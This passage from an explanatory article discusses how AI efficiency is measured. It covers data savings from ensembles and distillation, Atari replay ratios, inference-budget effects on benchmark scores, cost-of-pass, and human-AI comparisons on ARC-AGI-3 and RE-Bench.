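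One explanation comes from earlier theoretical work. If several features of a text can each help predict the next word, a single model may learn only one of them, while separately trained models may learn different ones. This may also be why the best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made each one overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Choosing the settings by testing one model at a time would have missed this improvement.

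The final recipe increases both the number of models and the size of each. Its estimated limit is 3.17.

#### From a lower loss to a data saving

To express the improvement in data, Kim and colleagues tuned the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the results. From this curve they read off D′, the amount of data the standard recipe would need to match the new method's loss. The saving is then:

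data saving = D′ / D

D is the amount of data the new method used. This is a compute-equivalent gain with data in place of compute.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saving |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 |
| Limit for one model with strong weight decay | 2.29 |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 |
| Limit for ensembles of ever more and larger models | 5.17 |

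The headline figure is 5.17, but 3.75 is better supported because it describes an ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained. The larger figure requires extending one curve to infinitely many models and then another to infinitely large ones. Each curve for model size fits three adjustable numbers to only four data points. For single models, the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 across three repetitions, which suggests that random variation is small. However, repeating the experiment cannot show whether the formula holds for much larger models.

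The fitted curves for all three recipes fall at nearly the same rate as data increases, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. At that rate, multiplying the data by 5.17 lowers the reducible loss by about 32%. Kim and colleagues infer from this similarity that the saving would persist with larger corpora. Their forecast is reasonable for a few billion tokens, but large developers train on several thousand times as much data as the largest corpus in the experiment.

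The gains also appeared on three benchmarks of everyday-reasoning and science questions, where the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before running these tests, so they could not have tuned the recipes to the results.

#### Compressing the ensemble

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues used distillation to reduce the compute needed. They had eight models, each with 300 million parameters, generate new text, then trained a single model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the original and generated text.

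| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 3.32 |
| Single model distilled from the ensemble | 3.36 |

The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model trained on the original text alone. The teachers had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so the text they generated, unlike the text Qwen2.5 wrote for Qwenfant, contained no information from outside the corpus. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher helped. A new model of the same size, trained on the teacher's output and the original text, reached about 3.43.

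#### A 17.5-fold saving on mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tested their methods by further training Llama 3.2 3B, an already pretrained Meta model. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A single copy trained with another team's original settings on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

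Part of that gain came from better settings. On the same 4 billion tokens, processing less text per update raised the average of a single model from 30.6% to 34.5%, and repeating the text raised it to 35.8%. Nobody retuned the run on 73 billion tokens in the same way, so a fair comparison might give a smaller saving. The figure also leaves out the text Llama was pretrained on, so it describes how much additional mathematical text a trained model needs, not how much a new model would need to learn mathematics.

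### Why the best data-limited recipe loses at equal compute

The ensemble of five models used an enormous amount of compute for such a small corpus. If each model followed the recipe's rule and read the text 16 times, the total was:

5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) × 16 = 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter when compute is limited and text is plentiful. Under this rule, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters and take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. The ensemble therefore used about 11,000 times as much compute as a compute-efficient run on the same text.

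A rival with the same 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and no limit on text would, by the Chinchilla rule, train one model with about 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, using each token once. The ensemble needs 3.75 times less data than the standard recipe, so its 200 million tokens are worth about 750 million under that recipe. The rival would have 28 times that amount and would almost certainly reach a much lower loss.

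The ensemble loses this comparison because it uses most of its compute to train on repeated text. A model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one, and training five models on the same pages repeats much of the work. Strong weight decay mainly prevents overfitting, but the rival model has little opportunity to overfit because it sees each text only once. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the final model, but it does not change the result because generating text and training another model take additional compute.

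BabyLM's exposure limit would exclude the recipe too. Each of its five models trains for 16 epochs, more than the ten or so that the contest allows, making 80 passes over the corpus in total. The recipe suits developers who have a small, valuable corpus, such as text in a rare language, and more compute than they can otherwise use. They would wrongly reject it if they compared methods at a small compute budget.

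### Frames and updates in Atari games

In reinforcement learning, the data are a system's own experiences, such as the frames of a video game or the movements of a robot. A computer can generate game frames quickly, but a robot takes an hour to collect an hour of experience. Researchers therefore limit the experience a system gets in games, to find methods that might also work where experience is slow to collect.

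The best-known test of this kind is Atari 100k. A learning program, called an agent, gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames of each game, or a little under two hours of play. The test does not limit how much the agent computes between actions. Many agents store their experiences and train on random samples of them, so they can learn from each frame many times. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per action, and raising it has much the same effect as adding epochs in language modelling.

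Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 with SimPLe, a model-based agent. Such an agent learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions and then trains on those predictions. SimPLe needed much less data to learn than Rainbow, a leading agent without such a model. The result seemed to show that learning a model of the world makes an agent more sample-efficient.

Van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) questioned this in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* Rainbow's standard settings were designed for runs of 200 million frames. With those settings, it takes 20,000 actions before it starts to learn, then makes one update for every four actions, so a run of 100,000 actions includes only 20,000 updates.

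The version of Rainbow retuned for the short run started learning after 1,600 actions and then made an update after every action, for a total of about 98,000 updates. It also used a smaller network and learned from rewards over 20 steps at a time instead of three.

These changes removed SimPLe's apparent advantage on the typical game. In later comparisons, the retuned Rainbow had a median score of 16.1% and SimPLe 14.4%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. SimPLe kept a higher mean, 44.3% against 28.5%, because it did very well on a few games. The two agents are therefore hard to rank, but the results no longer support a general claim that model-based learning needs less data.

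Rainbow caught up with SimPLe while using less practice. Its updates used 32 stored steps each, about 3.1 million in total, while SimPLe practised on 15.2 million simulated steps. In the original comparison, both systems had the same number of real frames, but SimPLe learned far more from each frame, partly because it spent more computation on it.

Extra updates eventually stop helping because an agent can overfit its early experience, as a language model can overfit its training text. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF, an agent that made eight updates per action with a much larger network. To keep the extra updates useful, they added weight decay and periodically reset part of the network. BBF reached roughly human-level scores on the benchmark.

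The best replay ratio depends on how long it takes to collect a frame compared with making an update. Suppose one agent needs 100,000 actions and makes eight updates per action, while another reaches the same score with 400,000 actions and one update for every four actions. The first makes 800,000 updates and the second 100,000. If each update takes the same time for both, the first agent is the better choice for a robot that takes a second to perform each action, because it spends about three and a half fewer days acting. In a simulator that produces thousands of frames a second, the second agent would finish sooner.

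## Scores at different inference budgets

Developers decide how much data and training compute to use before they release a model, but testers decide afterwards how much inference compute it may use on each task, so the same model can have many scores on one benchmark. In the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) describes how quickly the time models spend on a task has grown. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and a later model for hours on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Agents, which are models that use tools and work step by step on their own, now run for days or weeks.

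Inference compute can partly replace training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. At any given inference budget, models trained with more compute still scored higher.

### How extra compute raises a score

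A reasoning model can write more intermediate steps, and later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. An agent can also work on a task for longer. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try a different fix, using more tokens each round.

The third method is to try the task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

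1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 100 have a 99% chance. But the extra attempts only help a user who can recognise the correct answer, for example by running a program against a set of tests.

Without such a check, a model can submit its most common answer. This method, called majority voting, raised the score of Google's Minerva model on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but Brown notes that the gains flatten before 100 attempts. After enough attempts, the most common answer to each question stops changing, so further attempts don't correct the wrong ones.

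In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues warned that developers can raise accuracy through retries. They cite AlphaCode, a program for coding contests, in a passage that METR (2026) quotes. AlphaCode solved close to 0% of problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They conclude that accuracy can keep rising with more inference compute, with "seemingly no limit".

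The AlphaCode figures also show that such gains take more and more compute. Between 1,000 and a million retries, each tenfold increase added only about five percentage points. The gains were this small because the program's chance of success per attempt was far lower on hard problems than on easy ones. If every problem had been equally hard, a program that solved 15% of them with 1,000 retries would have solved practically all of them with a million.

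### Why a cap affects the score

Most tests set a limit on tokens, steps or time. AISI compared the number of tokens agents used in successful runs on software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour. A limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If an agent fails one of them, the tester can't tell whether it lacked the ability or just needed more tokens. In AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

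*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, objects that this pattern can be misread. A larger task has more steps, so it uses more compute even if the agent wastes none, which is different from using extra compute to get a better result on the same task. AISI's data fit this distinction, because even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens used more on longer tasks. A benchmark score can therefore rise with the budget because the agent can finish longer tasks, even if extra compute would do little for tasks that already fit within the cap.

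### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports score curves for models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers ran six models, three generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on five benchmarks. They also included earlier AISI results for two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

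The caps ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, and were 50 and 100 million on the other two. When the text in a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary so it could continue. It could submit up to 999 answers per task, but the run stopped if three in a row were essentially the same.

On the main benchmarks, each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that the program had saved its answer. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, or given a partial score on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

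The table compares the highest budget in common use with the budget in the experiment. The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
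| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench and HealthBench both appear to gain little from larger budgets, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget grew by only about a third, and the score was rising nearly as fast as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, the score hardly changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

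Which budget counts as usual is also a matter of judgment. Published TerminalBench tests allow between about 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues used the top of that range as the baseline for measuring gains. AISI's summary of the research instead uses a baseline of 1 million tokens, and reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises to 10 million.

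The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each is worth 8.3 percentage points. The gain also varied greatly between models.

#### Where the curves levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level if, between half the token cap and the full cap, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on one cybersecurity benchmark and three of five on the other. The results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving.

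The threshold for "still improving" was low. On TerminalBench, two late successes among a model's 430 runs in one condition would have been enough. So the same result for every model is better evidence than any single curve.

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In a medical conversation the model has nothing to run, and more reasoning cannot supply a fact it never learned. McFadyen and colleagues add that the automated grader or their own setup could also have caused the plateau.

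A score curve can level off because runs end before the model uses all its tokens. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs reached the token cap. A larger cap would have made little difference on the other four benchmarks unless the stopping rule or the instructions had also changed.

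#### Feedback and separate attempts

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Feedback on correctness made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. But a person with an unsolved expert question rarely has an answer key. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic for tasks such as programming and formal proofs, where a computer can check the result.

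Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. Scoring runs by only their first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

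McFadyen and colleagues then asked whether one long run was better than ten separate runs with a tenth of the tokens each. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
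| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

On HealthBench, where a score above the median counted as a success here, the same tokens added 28 points when divided among ten runs but almost nothing when used in one long run. The gain would be much smaller for someone who could not tell which of the ten replies was best. On the three benchmarks that require tools, each run needed millions of tokens in total before dividing them helped, because an agent that stops halfway through a repair has not solved the task. Newer models also benefited less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long run.

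The low end of these curves may also understate what the models could do with a small budget, because McFadyen and colleagues took the score at 1 million tokens from runs that could continue to 10 million or more. METR points out that an agent may plan differently if it knows its budget, just as a person would plan a one-day project differently from a one-week project. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have submitted something sooner. Similarly, a score from halfway through a training run can understate what a shorter run with its own learning-rate schedule would achieve.

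### How the budget changes the measured trend

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger inference budget, so a cap on the budget lowers the measured rate of progress as well as the scores. It estimated each model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

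The larger budget raised the frontier model's estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Suppose a model released a year earlier had a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one. Comparing the same two models would then show an eightfold improvement in a year with the small budget, or a doubling every four months, and a 28-fold improvement with the large one, or a doubling every two and a half months.

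McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task to find the source of such differences. On all six benchmarks they analysed this way, newer models solved more of the tasks in at least two runs. Newer models also solved those tasks more reliably on five of the six benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A ratio of tokens would therefore miss much of the progress, because it cannot be calculated for a task that the older model could not solve at any tested budget.

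MIRI also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, although scores still level off for models from every release period. It finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, whereas McFadyen and colleagues report that newer models usually gain faster once they begin to succeed. The evidence that newer models can use larger budgets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get more from each token.

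A high token cap has a disadvantage too, because models can succeed too often for the test to distinguish them. METR cites an AISI test in which success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. A low cap is therefore useful for ranking models, but the resulting score is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

### Brown's case against single scores

In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks hide both capabilities and trends that matter for safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. In his Stanford lecture, he applies the argument to tests of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Testers typically spend less than $100 on such a test, but a government could easily spend $10 million on inference. A model that fails at $100 may succeed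 at $10 million. Brown expects prices to fall, so results from expensive tests today can indicate what many people will be able to afford later.

A benchmark score alone doesn't show how many tokens a model used to reach it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, 0.9 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which scored 57.7%. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens on this benchmark and on two other coding tests, where its lead was larger. If GPT-5.4 would have lost accuracy with fewer tokens, the gap on SWE-Bench Pro might be wider than 0.9 points when both models use the same number. If both models' scores had already leveled off, the gap would stay the same, and GPT-5.5's only other advantage would be that it needs fewer tokens.

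Results from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, support Brown's doubts about early plateaus. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that the researchers who collected the data expected scores to level off as the AI systems made more attempts, but with more data, the scores kept rising. joelbkr suspects that other benchmarks understate performance in the same way, and mentions one that gives agents ten hours on a single H100 chip.

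However, a full curve is expensive to measure, and Brown concedes that measuring it at the largest budgets may not be possible. The only certain way to learn what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. He therefore wants safety tests to project performance at larger budgets from results at smaller ones. AISI is developing methods for this, but it lists how accurate such projections are as an open question. A projection also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and the curves for HealthBench and RE-Bench show how much shapes can differ.

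METR considers a single score sufficient once the curve is nearly flat. A tester can easily check this by doubling the budget once. If the score barely changes, the full curve would probably add little, although this check could miss tasks that need 100 times the budget.

### Tokens, prices and seconds

The horizontal axis of a score curve needs a unit, and each common choice can change the comparison.

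Tokens are easy to count but do not represent a fixed amount of computation, because models differ in their active parameters and in how they split text. Testers also count tokens differently. Some limit only the tokens the model writes, while McFadyen and colleagues also included those it reads. An agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step, so a total that includes reading can be many times the length of the text. Providers charge little for this rereading because they store the processed text. Google gives a 95% discount on such tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026.

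Price accounts for how much a model reads and writes, and for its size, in a single unit that matters to buyers. But it also includes the provider's profit margin and any discounts. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 at half the standard price to customers who accept slower processing, and at 2.5 times the standard price to those who want priority. The same answer can therefore cost five times as much with priority as with slower processing.

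Response time depends on the server as well as the model. OpenAI reports that a better way of dividing work among its chips made token generation more than 20% faster.

These units can diverge widely, as they do for two recent Google models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) uses the testing firm's general index to compare Neon at its highest effort setting with the slightly older Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

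| Measure | Neon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 61 | 60 |
| Output tokens per task (Carbon = 1) | 1.15 | 1 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $20 |
| Cost per task | $6.44 | $7.76 |
| Output tokens per second | 110 | 57 |
| Minutes per task | 21 | 36 |

Neon is less efficient than Carbon in tokens but more efficient in minutes and, at Carbon's standard price, in dollars. Until 30 November, Google offered Carbon at half that price, which would bring its cost to about $3.88 per task, compared with $6.44 for Neon. Carbon was therefore cheaper when Neon came out, but was due to become more expensive less than two weeks later, solely because the discount was ending.

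Scores and costs also depend on the effort setting. At high effort, one step below the maximum, Neon matched Carbon's index score of 60 for less than half of Carbon's standard cost. Moving to maximum effort therefore raised Neon's cost by at least two thirds for one more point on the index. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but only 28.0% at the maximum.

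#### Similar coding scores at about half the cost

Neon is also an example of how listing cost can show differences between models that their scores don't. Artificial Analysis tested it as a coding agent alongside two Anthropic models.

| Model | Coding index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

The scores are practically equal, but Neon cost 46% less than Opus 5.5 and 56% less than Fable 5.2. A buyer with similar tasks has a good reason to try Neon first. The result is weaker evidence of which model needs less computation, because Google and Anthropic may have different margins and chips. Each model also worked in its own company's coding program, which may account for part of the difference. Each row shows the score and cost at only one effort setting. All three models ran at high or maximum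 effort, where accepting a slightly lower score might save a lot of money.

Leaderboards now publish some of the information needed for such comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) added per-task measurements to its general index in June. The firm calculates costs from the token counts that providers report and its own measurements of how often providers reuse stored text. Its tests still have caps, such as 500 steps per task on one office-work benchmark and 50 on another.

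### Cost-of-pass

When a user can check answers and retry, cost and success rate combine into a single figure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of success

The formula follows from the average number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average to succeed once. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass.

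The table compares two invented models on one problem. The last column adds $0.20 for checking each answer, which the formula leaves out.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost-of-pass | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| B | $0.60 | 90% | $0.67 | $0.89 |

A produces correct answers more cheaply when checking them costs almost nothing, as with a program that has good tests. If a person must read each answer, B is cheaper, because A's user pays for an average of five checks per correct answer.

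Erol and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a correct answer separately for each problem, which avoids a misleading average. Suppose a model costs $0.10 per attempt and always solves half the problems on a test but never solves the others. Dividing the cost by the average success rate gives $0.20, but no number of retries will solve the second half, so the cost of a correct answer there is infinite. To keep their averages finite, they use the cost of the model or a human expert, whichever is lower, for each problem.

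The cheapest model depended on the difficulty of the task. On adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the average cost was $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and $14.67 with the small GPT-4o mini. o3-mini was cheaper there despite its higher price per token because it failed less often.

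Majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, rarely justified their cost by this measure. Voting over ten answers costs ten times as much as one answer, so it lowers the cost-of-pass only if it makes success more than ten times as likely. Minerva's rise from 33.6% to 50.3% multiplied its success rate by 1.5, less than the doubling needed to offset the cost of even a second answer.

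But a user who cannot check the answers may still want to pay for voting, because a wrong answer does harm that cost-of-pass does not include. METR describes another approach, which is to choose the budget with the highest value after costs. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks at a budget of $1 per task and 70% at $4 per task. If a solved task is worth $20, the smaller budget yields an average of $11 per task after costs and the larger one $10. If a solved task is worth $100, the larger budget is better, at $66 compared with $59.

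## Comparing AI systems with people at equal experience, time or cost

Cost-of-pass can include people by counting an expert's fee as the cost. But people and AI systems have few other units in common, because a person's work has no token count and no agreed FLOP count. Researchers have therefore compared them by how much practice they need, how many moves they make, how long they work and how much they cost.

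### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high score on a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system already knows about a task, and experience is what it learns about the task in practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution must go beyond what worked in practice. Each task contributes roughly this much to a system's intelligence:

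value of the task · skill · generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three terms with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and a programmer who could build on the untrained system would need only 700 more bits. The system's priors are then 0.3, because it already supplies 300 of the 1,000 bits. Experience is the sum of what each new piece of data contributes to the missing part. If two systems with priors of 0.3 reach the same skill, one with experience of 0.2 and the other with 0.7, their denominators (priors plus experience) are 0.5 and 1.0. Other things being equal, the first system is twice as intelligent on that task by this measure.

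Experience in this sense differs from the amount of data. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten of 100 steps and the rest are repetitive, only those ten count towards its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner who needs them. BabyLM's limit on exposure, by contrast, counts every repetition for every model.

Chollet would compare a machine with a person by choosing tasks that both can learn and a skill level that both can reach, then measuring how much experience each needs to get there. This is a fixed-target comparison with experience as the resource.

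The main objection is that nobody can measure priors or experience well. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so anyone using the formula must approximate. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not established exactly what people know at birth. An adult also brings decades of life to a test, and a pretrained model brings trillions of tokens of text (a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13). The formula treats all of this as priors, but nobody can say how much of it helps with a particular puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue, questions more broadly whether intelligence in the ordinary sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence.

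In practice, Chollet addresses this by choosing tasks where acquired knowledge doesn't help. His tests require only a basic understanding of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry, which people seem to have from birth. They avoid language, symbols and familiar games. The ARC-AGI puzzles follow these rules.

This approach fails if developers train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether intentionally or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model used 3 for green and 6 for magenta, as ARC-AGI files do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the numbering.

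### Human hours and machine frames

Older comparisons in video games counted only playing time. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and did about as well as a professional games tester on many of them. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each, or about 926 hours at 60 frames a second, roughly 460 times as long.

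That ratio overstates how much more slowly DQN learned, because the tester could recognise a ladder or an enemy at first sight, while DQN started with random parameters. Later agents closed most of the gap in playing time. BBF needed about as much play as the tester, but it could replay its stored experience far more often than a person could, and people still had more prior knowledge.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

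ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests people and AI systems on new games. Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The test counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Ten members of the public tried each game once. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it. The score for a level is:

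level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An agent that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 moves scores 1%. The Foundation caps the credit for beating people at slightly more than 100%, so one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes one third.

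Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes agents that finish levels in more moves than people need. An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many moves as people scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The score therefore cannot replace a count of levels solved.

The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. The baseline also leaves out people who failed a level, so it represents the pace of a typical successful player. A typical member of the public might do worse.

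#### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports far higher scores with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model can write notes and carry them forward. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

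| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra cost less to test when it reasoned more per move, because it needed fewer moves. The choice of harness had a larger effect. At maximum effort, the provider adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

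*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role, because the same adapter would not help a model that could not work out the rules. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies memory but no strategies for the games. Harnesses designed for this benchmark, by contrast, can include their designers' ideas about how to play. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the gain depended on whether those ideas suited the game.

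According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. She still gave the same two headline scores three days later, so details such as the 96% figure are less certain than those scores.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter in December. Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which limits entrants' hardware, with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics chip and nine hours of running time. These entries used far less hardware than a leading commercial model, but their developers built them for ARC-AGI. They also played different games from Astra, so the scores can't be ranked together.

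#### Fewer moves at a higher price

Astra uses fewer moves than people but costs more per game. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session in which they completed about nine games on average, plus $5 for each game they solved. That comes to at most about $21 per game, one sixteenth of Astra's cost. The gap would be smaller if the human figure included the testing centre and failed attempts. The ARC-AGI-3 score does not reflect this difference in cost.

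Moves are also an incomplete measure of how a player thinks. According to *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), they are useful evidence of efficient behaviour, but even similar sequences of moves do not show that people and models formed the same concepts.

### Equal hours in RE-Bench

For paid work, time and cost matter more than the number of moves. In 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, an early comparison of AI agents and people at equal time. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems, such as making GPU code run faster. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and ran AI agents on the same problems.

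| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The totals could cover several separate attempts, with only the best one counted, so the last row does not describe one person working for 32 hours. The experts may also have had help from AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that RE-Bench allowed the experts to use language models.

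These results describe models from 2024, but they remain a clear real case of a ranking that reverses with the budget.

Even if an agent achieves more than a person with $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR (2026) proposes an "apple-picking" model to explain why. In this model, an agent can make only certain kinds of improvement. It makes most of those quickly and cheaply in the first run, leaving few for a second. People are slower but can make the improvements that the agent can't.

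### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses an agent's ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR first times people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

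log-odds of success = b · ln(horizon / human time)

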